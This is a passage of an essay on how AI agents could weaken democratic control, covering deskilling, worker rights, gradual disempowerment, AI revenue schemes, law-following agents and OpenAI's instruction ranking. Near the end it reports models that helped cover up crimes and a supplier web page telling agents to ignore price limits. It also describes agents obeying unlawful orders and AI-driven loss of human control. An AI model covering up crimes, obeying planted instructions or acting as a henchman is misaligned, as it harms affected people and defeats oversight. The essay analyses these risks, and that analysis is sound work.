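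There is stronger evidence that AI stops novices from building skills than that it erodes the skills of experts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that even the randomised trials don't establish a lasting loss of skill. If the harm is to novices, firms will notice it late, because most people who supervise agents in 2026 learned their work without agents. The shortage of skilled supervisors would appear when today's supervisors retire.

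### How shared knowledge could collapse

An employer can at least see some benefit in training its own staff. Much of what people learn at work benefits strangers, though, and nobody pays them for that part. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of what accurate AI advice could do to this shared knowledge. With a doctor as the example, it runs as follows:

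1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about this patient. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
2. Studying a difficult case produces both. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, while the general insight mostly helps other doctors, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study.
3. An AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient. Further study now adds less to her decision, so she does less of it.
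4. Less study means fewer new insights for everyone. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change, so the shared stock shrinks.
5. With less general knowledge to draw on, studying a case pays even less, and the next group of doctors studies less again.

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. In the model, a 1% fall in the reward for studying reduces effort by about ε%, where ε is the elasticity of effort. When the stock of knowledge X is small, keeping it constant takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2).

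If people's effort is just enough to maintain the stock of knowledge and the stock then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only by half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge shrinks further. The threshold between recovery and further decline is ε = 4.

Above that line there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little knowledge to pass it eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its knowledge. Below the line there is no tipping point, but knowledge still declines as AI becomes more accurate. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the actual elasticity.

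In the model, more accurate advice makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators hold accuracy near the best level by adding random noise to AI recommendations. If knowledge has already fallen too far, regulators would suspend the recommendations until it recovers, then allow them again under a permanent cap on accuracy. The best cap is always below the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. In a very large community with an elasticity of 5, it would be about 83% of that level.

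### Objections to the model and to a cap on accuracy

A cap on AI accuracy would mean giving sick people worse advice than the machine could have given, to preserve knowledge that other people may need in twenty years. Few elected governments could or should defend that. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that accuracy has too many dimensions to write into a rule, and that a country with leading AI companies would have little interest in an international limit. They think rules for single professions are more realistic.

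They also challenge the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. It already does in mathematics and in structural biology, where it has predicted the shapes of huge numbers of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI produce some general knowledge itself. The stock then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In a separate extension, AI improves how people pool what they know, and the pessimistic result holds only if pooling doesn't improve too fast.

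That reply matters less for democratic control than for science. A published proof or protein structure adds to recorded knowledge, but it doesn't train a doctor to recognize when an agent's advice is wrong.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it is alike and lives for one period, so no older person teaches a younger one. Real professions have teachers, which should make their knowledge more durable. But they get new teachers by hiring and training juniors, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks can stop people from passing on skills that nobody has written down.

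The available data are consistent with the model but don't confirm it. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis instead of disappearing. Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether AI recommendations get worse as public knowledge shrinks. This wouldn't test the original model, in which the AI stays accurate and people lose the knowledge they need to use its advice.

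Two of the model's other results support better policies than a cap. The first is that pooling knowledge more widely always makes people better off, so governments could pay for open case libraries and public technical forums. The second is that effort varies less where institutions require it. The MIT Stone Center notes in its summary of the work that AI would erode shared knowledge, but not eliminate it, in professions with mandatory training.

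### Whether education supports democracy

These worries often rest on a larger claim that a less educated population would be less able to keep its democracy. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the classic case in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He found that stable democracies were richer, more urban and better educated than less stable democracies and dictatorships. He thought widespread education was close to a necessary condition for democracy.

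Edward Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Andrei Shleifer (2007) argue in *Why Does Democracy Need Education?* that schooling favors democracy over dictatorship because it teaches people to cooperate and makes joining in easier and more rewarding. A dictator can reward a small group of supporters generously, while a democracy depends on a large number of potential defenders who each gain little from defending it and are tempted to leave the job to others.

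Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the knowledge collapse model, is also among the main sceptics of the link between education and democracy. With Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared, he showed in *From Education to Democracy?* (2005) that the link disappears when each country is compared with its own past. Countries where schooling grew faster did not become more democratic than others. The pattern Lipset saw could therefore come from older differences between countries, such as how colonisers governed them, which affected both schools and politics.

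That finding seriously weakens the simple version of the claim, but it doesn't settle the question. Average schooling changes slowly, and a better-educated generation may need decades to change how a country is governed, so a study covering a few decades could miss a real effect. In *The Democratic Transition* (2014), Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg used data going back to 1870 and found that primary schooling did predict later democracy.

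Evidence about individuals is more useful here because it shows what education changes. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer, Miguel and Thornton, 2016) follows up a randomised scholarship programme in Kenya that had raised girls' test scores and kept more of them in secondary school. It reports that the young women knew more about politics and were less willing to accept authority. They were no more likely to plan to vote or take part in their communities, and they became more inclined to see political violence as legitimate. Education seems to make people more willing to question orders, but they also need some lawful way to act on their objections.

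None of this research measures what happens when adults stop understanding their own work, so it can't show that AI will weaken democracy that way. It does support the narrower conclusion that knowledge and legal rights are most useful together. A clerk who spots a false entry can't do much without protection, and a works council can't use its veto well if none of its members understand the system.

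### Keeping skills in use

The law can require employers to train people, and German law goes some way towards this. When an employer changes jobs so much that employees' skills no longer suffice, the works council, which staff elect to represent them, has a say in introducing training. That rule helps when a new machine is harder to operate than the old one. But an agent often leaves staff with more skill than the job uses, and they eventually lose the skill they don't use. Where agents are used, a training duty would have to cover skills that people need only when something goes wrong.

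Aviation has faced the loss of skills through automation for decades. In 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of autopilot was eroding their skills. An office could similarly have employees handle some cases without an agent. If the agent saves an employee 30 minutes on each of 20 daily cases, doing two of them unaided gives up one of the ten hours saved. The unaided cases would also show whether the employee could still do the job.

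Such practice is hard to enforce. In early pilots for Shen and Tamkin's trial, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Better tools may help more than bans. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with feedback that prompts users to notice how much thinking they hand over. It also notes that in earlier studies, assistants that withhold direct answers have prevented losses but have not yet left people better off than working without AI.

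### Protecting people who refuse or report

Workers who understand a problem also need protection from retaliation if they report it. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires firms with at least 50 workers to set up a reporting channel, and requires an employer that punishes a whistleblower to prove it had another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of it. Since January 2026, California has protected certain staff at developers of the most advanced models who report catastrophic risks.

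These laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct or severe danger. A bank clerk who reports that an AI loan agent is careless, but can't point to a rule it has broken, may have no protection. The laws also can't help where no employee sees what the agent does. Giving some staff a right to read agents' logs and take what they find to a regulator would restore some of the oversight a firm loses when it removes people from the process.

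If an employee refuses a task, a manager can get round the refusal by asking an agent to do it. The law can prevent this by requiring a qualified person's signature. For example, if an engineer must personally approve a bridge design, the firm can't build the bridge without her approval. This works only if she has time to check the design, since hurried reviewers tend to approve whatever they are given, and if she fears losing her professional licence more than losing her job. Requiring a signature for every decision would be far too expensive, but it makes sense for acts such as filing company accounts or releasing a medicine, where one person's refusal could prevent great harm.

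### Works councils, unions and board seats

A worker who refuses alone is easy to punish, so many countries also give workers collective rights. Germany has gone further than most with codetermination, which lets employees take part in company decisions through works councils and seats on the board. A German works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, works councils have also had the right to call in an outside expert when the employer plans to use AI.

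That power has limits. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed, and the court found that the employer was not monitoring anyone. Because the right protects workers from surveillance, it may not cover an AI system that takes over their tasks without recording what they do.

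Spain's labour ministry appointed a group of academics, the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work. The committee's *Towards a Right to Shape AI* proposes that works councils be able to shape, approve or veto any AI system that affects working life, including those used for hiring, monitoring and customer service. In multinational companies, a decision would need majorities on both the company's board and its European Works Council, which today has only the right to be informed and consulted. The company would pay for two experts a year to advise the council, one of them on AI.

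A veto would have given the staff in the redundancy example a say before the agent was installed, when it would have been easiest to change. But a works council answers to current employees, whose interests can differ from the public's. It might block an agent that threatens jobs even if that agent makes fewer mistakes with customers' money, or accept one that cheats customers but protects wages. Under the double majority, either side could also refuse to agree. Germany's conciliation board seems better, provided its chair can consider the effects on people outside the firm.

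Union agreements can achieve some of this without a new law. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from using its output to reduce their credit. Unions can tailor such agreements to one trade and renegotiate them every few years. But the agreements depend on a union strong enough to stop work, which most office workers who now use agents don't have.

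The Spanish committee would also give workers a third of board seats in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. It cites Germany as a model for the larger firms, but only the coal and steel industries have had full equality between workers and shareholders there. In other German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has the casting vote.

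*Labor in the Boardroom*, by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), compares German stock corporations founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform. The reform removed the requirement for one-third worker representation on the boards of new firms but kept it for the older ones. Firms with worker directors paid about the same wages as firms without them and, if anything, invested more. This suggests that worker directors don't drive away investment, but also that they don't shift much power. Worker directors also don't always catch wrongdoing. They held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was selling cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and outsiders exposed the fraud.

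| Instrument | What it protects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training duties | Ability to notice errors | Usually cover new tasks, not unused skills |
| Practice without AI | Ability to notice errors | Costs time and is easy to evade |
| Whistleblower protection | Reporting | Needs a witness and usually a breach of law |
| Required signatures | Refusal | Too costly for routine decisions |
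| Union agreements | Bargaining over how firms use AI | Need a union that can stop work |
| Works councils | Influence before a system arrives | Represent current staff, not the public |
| Board seats | Access to company plans | Shareholders usually keep the last word |

A government that could pick only two of these measures would do best to choose practice without AI and required signatures in high-risk work, because the other measures rely on people who understand the work and still have a role in it. Works council rights over AI come next. Board seats may be worth having for other reasons, but there is little evidence that they would change how firms use agents.

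### When firms no longer need the workers

A serious objection to all these measures is that employers have listened to workers largely because they needed their labor. If agents can do the work, workers lose that leverage, and any rights based on it may not last.

Workers could quickly lose the leverage a strike gives them once agents can do most of their work. Suppose a firm has sales of £1 million a day and 1,000 employees who cost it £40,000 a year each, or about £110,000 a day in total. If they strike and all work stops, the firm loses £1 million a day in sales and saves £110,000 in wages, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If agents can keep 90% of sales going, it loses only £100,000 a day and still saves £110,000. The strike then leaves the firm about £10,000 a day better off, and its managers may question whether to employ these people at all.

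Workers' legal rights don't depend on their day-to-day leverage, but many depend on headcount. A German company with 2,100 employees must give them half the seats on its supervisory board. If it replaces 1,700 of them with agents, it drops below 500, the level at which worker seats normally begin, and may not have to give the remaining 400 any, even if it sells as much as before. The Spanish committee's thresholds have the same flaw. Lawmakers could base such thresholds on revenue, or let workers keep the rights they had before automation, but 400 people would then hold half the board seats in a company whose decisions affect many more.

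German coal mining offers some evidence on both sides. Workers in coal and steel won equal board representation in 1951, when West Germany couldn't rebuild without them, after more than nine in ten of those balloted had voted to strike. Cheaper fuels later made the miners unnecessary. Coal mining employed about 600,000 people in the late 1950s, and the last hard-coal mine closed in 2018. Yet the miners' unions and board seats lasted for decades after the country had stopped depending on them, and helped to secure early retirement and transfers in place of mass dismissals.

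But protecting the miners cost a great deal of public money, much of it raised from people who still had jobs in other industries. If agents replaced workers in most industries at once, far fewer people would still have jobs, and the state would depend less on wages. The miners' experience therefore supports securing rights early, but it gives little reason to expect those rights to hold through a much wider change.

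This problem affects ownership less, because a share carries a vote whether or not its owner has a job. The Spanish committee proposes European funding to help employees gradually buy the companies they work for, including AI companies. But the employees of a highly automated firm would be a small, lucky group, and people who had never worked there would get nothing. Workers who sold their shares would also lose the votes that came with them.

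## Keeping government dependent on its citizens

Governments may also need working people less. A state funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep people employed, and one that needs soldiers, clerks and police officers has to keep enough of them willing to serve. If AI systems generate most of the income and do most of the work, citizens will still have votes but little else to bargain with. Researchers disagree about whether votes would be enough to maintain democratic control.

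### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system trying to take over. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
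3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, for example.
6. If all the systems drift the same way, people could end up unable to influence decisions or command resources, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

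The argument rests mostly on the idea that states serve their citizens because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Britain fits this account fairly well. In February 1918, when the war effort depended on almost everyone, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Even a dictator needs police officers to turn up for work, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

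AI could weaken each of these ties. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated and employed. Automated surveillance and weapons need fewer people to operate them, so fewer people are in a position to disobey. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to challenge a decision without an AI system of their own. Elections could continue while ministers approve policies that neither they nor the voters really understand. A country that held back from using AI in these ways might fall behind its rivals, much as a firm does when it keeps a check that its competitors have dropped.

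Pensioners complicate this argument. Most do no paid work and couldn't fight a war, but many governments treat them generously, largely because they vote in large numbers. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers expect to draw pensions later, so the treatment of pensioners doesn't show that votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone worked.

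### Whether everyone would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that states might care less about ordinary citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.

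Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small elite, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people didn't intend. If the systems are well aligned, handing decisions to them could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. A slow process would also leave time to study the problem and respond.

Defenders of the argument answer that shares protect their owners only while a state enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, which someone without wages can't do. Defenders also doubt that formal authority alone gives much real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects. The example also partly supports the other side, because English kings resisted losing their power, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war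 over it.

If a government's AI systems obey the president personally, the president becomes far more powerful, but if they serve the institution as a whole, even the president may end up approving whatever they propose. Davidson seems right that the paper doesn't show how the people at the top would lose control of well-aligned systems. But a country in which a few hundred owners and officials decide everything has already lost democratic control, whether or not those people later lose power to machines.

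Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people would fight back. In these scenarios, each loss of influence leads to another, and hardly anyone organises to stop it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Jedlička also expects workers and investors who depend on the AI industry to form a rival camp and defend it.

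Countries would probably also take different paths. The European Union has stronger employment protection and welfare systems than the United States, which may help it absorb job losses, and China's Communist Party could restrict AI for its own reasons. This makes a single worldwide slide less likely than the paper suggests.

Opposition looks likely but may not succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the movement collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Protests are likely to work best while the government still needs people to police them.

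### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their income without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what happens when a state depends less on its people. Citizens who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep generals and rich families loyal. A government that relied on AI profits might behave the same way.

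Oil-rich countries are less democratic than others on average, but that doesn't prove that oil is the reason. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make a country dependent on its resources, rather than the reverse. For instance, factories and banks tend to leave a country at war, which makes it more dependent on the oil that remains.

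In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Acemoglu and his co-authors had used the same approach to question the link between education and democracy. In the 2008 draft of the paper, Haber and Menaldo report that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

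Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyze the same data by period. They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries gained control of that money in the 1970s, and that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after this change.

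If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. Oil became politically dangerous when governments captured the profits, and public ownership of AI companies would let governments capture those profits too. However, the finding is about dictatorships surviving, and it gives much less reason to think that oil money destroys established democracies.

Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for women by 1913, long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and governments normally plan to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes. If strong institutions made the difference, countries that already have them stand a good chance of keeping them, provided they write the rules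 for AI revenue before it becomes large. In countries without such institutions, AI revenue could make dictators more secure.

But Norway has never tested the hardest part of the argument, because its government still depends on its citizens for both money and staff. Oil provides some of the state's revenue, but most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, and Norwegians still staff government offices, the police and the army.

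The Gulf monarchies show that a state's need for people's labour is not enough to give them influence. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates, and the economy would stop without them, but they have no vote. People also need legal rights or a real chance to organise, and these can outlast the need for their labour if they secure them while they are still needed.

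### A budget without most of its wage taxes

A hypothetical economy shows how much a fall in wages could change a government's finances. It produces 100 units of income a year. Workers receive 60 as wages, taxed at 30%, and owners receive 40 as capital income, taxed at 15%. The government collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in total.

AI then cuts the workers' share to 20% of output. If tax rates and output stay the same, revenue falls to 18. The government can get back to 24 by raising the tax on capital to 22.5%. Revenue would also return to 24 at the old tax rates if output grew to about 133.

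| Illustrative figures | Before | Wages fall | Higher capital tax | Higher output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 80 | 107 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

The government can repair its budget fairly easily, but neither way of doing so makes it depend on workers again. After the tax rise, capital supplies three quarters of the revenue, the share that wages used to supply, so a finance minister would now worry more about a data centre moving abroad than about mass redundancies.

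Restoring the budget also does nothing for the workers, whose take-home pay has fallen from 42 to 14. To replace the missing 28 as well as pay for public services, the government would need to raise 52, which would require a capital tax of 57.5%. If output doubled to 200, a capital tax of only 16.25% would pay for the same services and bring workers' incomes back to 42. The tax needed therefore depends heavily on how much AI adds to output, but even with high growth, people without bargaining power might be unable to make the government share the gains.

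### Whom each remedy empowers

A high tax on capital is hard for one country to collect, because AI companies can move their profits to places with low taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. The tax, perhaps 10 cents on $1 of tokens, would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs. Countries with no AI companies of their own would get revenue too.

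The companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts. If they couldn't verify a count from outside, they would charge a standard rate based on average use. If that failed, they would inspect the system itself. Models that people run on their own hardware remain an unsolved problem.

The proposal exempts business use that isn't final consumption, so as not to discourage investment. This is a serious weakness, because a firm that replaces its payroll clerks with an agent would apparently pay no tax on it. Irwin and colleagues argue that taxes on AI should remove the advantage machines get when governments tax labour more heavily than capital, but the exemption would leave much of that advantage in place. They also want governments to pass the tax soon, while they still have reasons to care about citizens. The tax would raise money for legislatures without increasing citizens'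 power over them.

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares that would go into a public fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

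One of Sanders's three reasons for taking shares is that the models learned from material that nearly everyone helped to create (People's Policy Project, 2026). Unlike taxes, shares can also come with votes, and an owner with half the votes could block a dangerous decision before any regulator had a rule against it.

Seven commissioners would cast those votes. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If they decide by majority, four people could determine how the fund votes in every large AI company in the country. A president with a loyal Congress could fill the commission with allies, and would then have influence over the companies as well as the government.

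According to Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, the economist Cecilia Rikap objects that ownership is not the same as control. A commissioner voting on whether to train a new model would still depend on the company's staff to explain what the model could do. Rikap also thinks American ownership would be unfair to people elsewhere whose data went into the models, and she calls for international, democratic control. International control would be fairer but much harder to set up, and voters would find it harder to remove the people in charge. Jacobin adds that public ownership does not settle who makes the decisions, and would look first to the people AI affects most to make them.

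Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, fear that the companies would end up influencing the government. Every rule that reduced the companies' profits would also reduce the public's dividend. Schneier and Sanders point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. They say the country's wealth fund holds the oil stakes, but the fund invests only abroad, and a ministry holds the state's controlling stake in Equinor, the national oil company. Their point about conflicting interests still applies, and a dividend that reached every voter would make the conflict worse.

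Schneier and Nathan Sanders would treat revenue and control as separate problems. Taxes would raise the revenue, and public institutions would build their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable, and a public model gives people an alternative only if it is good enough to use. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) suggests purpose trusts, which would bind AI companies to stated public purposes without putting them all under one government. Several trusts with different purposes would be harder for a president to capture than one commission.

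Other schemes would pay people directly. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has called for a public fund to share the gains from AI, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income. Such payments would prevent much poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who used to support the government with their taxes would then depend on it for their income. This would shift power from citizens to the government.

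Alaska's experience suggests that this risk is real but limited. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on a yearly budget decision. Still, voters made the cut a major election issue, and the payments continue. Alaskans could defend their dividend because their elections worked and most of them had other income.

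Universal capital, in which each citizen personally owns shares, would be harder to take away. In the invented economy, suppose all citizens owned equal parts of half the capital and the tax on all capital were 22.5%. Of the 24 in revenue, 9 would come from citizens' shares and 6 from their wages, so the government would again get most of its money from ordinary people. But citizens would find it harder to withhold this tax than their labour, because the government could collect it from companies before they paid dividends. People in debt might also sell their shares, unless the law stopped them.

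| Remedy | Who gains power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Legislatures, including those of countries without AI companies | Exempts much business use |
| Public ownership (the Sanders bill) | The commission, and the president and Congress who choose it | Makes the public's income depend on the companies' profits |
| Public AI models | Public institutions, and users who can switch | Need to be good enough to compete |
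| Universal income | Whoever sets the payment | Recipients depend on the government |
| Universal capital | Individual citizens | Small shareholders rarely influence a company |

Universal capital does the most to give citizens assets of their own, and taxes on AI are the easiest to introduce soon. Public ownership makes more sense in a country where courts and elections can restrain the people who control the votes that come with ownership. None of these measures would stop a government from using AI to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation it needs.

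### When governments replace their own officials

Suppose a president orders officials to strike 100,000 eligible voters off the electoral register, and the job takes 200 clerks. If each clerk has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that none of them does either is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. If AI agents do the work and only ten people supervise them, that chance rises to 60%.

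Real clerks don't decide independently. Fear may keep them all quiet, one refusal may encourage others, or the president may have hired them for their loyalty. And a single objection may not stop the order. But the example shows why the number of people involved matters. Kulveit and colleagues note that human officials can form their own power bases and challenge authority on principle, and that leaders may prefer AI systems partly because these systems do neither.

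The United Arab Emirates plans to go further than most countries by moving half of its federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's April 2026 government release, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office reports that the cabinet later approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees.

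Much of this could improve people's lives. An agent that renews a permit in two minutes saves time, and it can't demand a bribe. Training may also help staff supervise the agents better. However, the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives a minister with doubts about an agent a reason to keep quiet. The announcement contains nothing about how residents could appeal against an agent's decision.

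The Emirates also have large oil revenues and rulers whom citizens can't vote out, both of which are dangerous conditions in the disempowerment argument. If agents replace many of the state's officials, the rulers will need the consent of even fewer people. A democracy that adopted the same plan would still have elections and independent courts, but it would lose some of the officials who warn courts and voters when something is wrong.

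Government agents that issue permits or answer tax questions pose little threat to democratic control if people can appeal to a human official. The danger is much greater when agents decide whom to investigate, arrest or remove from the electoral register. A sensible rule would require a minimum number of officials from more than one institution to personally approve such actions, and would protect officials who refuse.

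### Agents that put the law above their principal

Another way to replace the clerks' refusals is to build agents that also refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey the law even when their principals order them not to. They call an agent that would break the law for its principal an "AI henchman". They consider obedience to the law especially important for agents that exercise government power.

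O'Keefe and colleagues would change current law by placing legal duties directly on agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. An agent that received the order about the electoral register would check whether removing those voters was legal, and refuse if it wasn't. The same restraint would have stopped the agents in Anthropic's shop from agreeing to buy onion futures.

Developers would first have to make the restraint reliable. Current training can't guarantee it, since most of the models tested in *I must delete the evidence* often helped cover up crimes. A government could also retrain an agent to remove the restraint. Outside auditors would therefore need to test the version the government runs, and any change to the agent's legal duties should need the consent of a body the president doesn't control.

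The law is also often unclear. An agent that refused every order that might be illegal could paralyse a government, while one that refused only when it was certain an order was illegal would carry out many unlawful ones. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to pause when the stakes are high and ask an independent legal officer rather than the principal, who wants the order carried out.

A stronger objection is that voters elected the president but not the company that trained the agent. If the company's training determines how the agent reads the constitution, the company gains a kind of veto over the government. But human officials already have to refuse unlawful orders, and when they do, courts decide who was right. Agents should likewise follow court rulings, even those that contradict their own reading of the law.

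Even an AI agent that always obeys the law can't protect people from a bad law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. An agent that followed the letter of the law might have carried out every law that government then passed, while a human official could have refused on moral grounds.

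## Deciding who writes the rules that agents follow

When an AI agent refuses an unlawful order or carries out a bad law to the letter, it is following rules that somebody, usually its developer, trained into it. Legislatures can ban particular uses of AI, but companies mostly decide whose instructions an agent follows when two people disagree, and what it refuses to do for anyone.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

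OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the revision of 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to these values, but they often conflict, so an agent's behaviour depends heavily on whose instructions take priority. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds this order of priority "fundamentally unchanged".

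The table follows the ranking in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), with examples from a retailer's purchasing agent. It uses "deployer" for what OpenAI calls a "developer", a business that builds on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Who sets the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Don't help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it between products | Extra safeguards for users under 18 |
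| Deployer | The retailer | Never spend more than $500 on an order |
| User | The employee giving the task | Order 40 boxes of paper |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Web pages, quoted text and results from tools | A supplier's page telling agents to ignore price limits |

If the employee asks for a $700 order, the agent should refuse, because the retailer outranks the employee. If the retailer asks for help with something a root rule forbids, the agent should also refuse, because OpenAI outranks the retailer. When two root rules conflict, the agent should do nothing by default.

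Affected parties have no place in this ranking. A supplier who emails the agent about an unpaid bill has no more authority over it than a random web page. This is a sensible defence against fraud, as the forged board minutes in the newsroom experiment showed, but it leaves outsiders dependent on whatever protection OpenAI has written into the higher levels. OpenAI gives deployers broad freedom partly because it expects firms that restrict their users too much to lose business. That competition does little for people who were never the firm's customers, such as rejected job applicants.

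The October revision added a rule that agents shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act, which addresses one of the main dangers of long delegation chains. Under the revision, models should also support human oversight, correction and shutdown. But it moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice. Side effects fall largely on people who gave no instructions, so letting users override the rule seems a poor choice.

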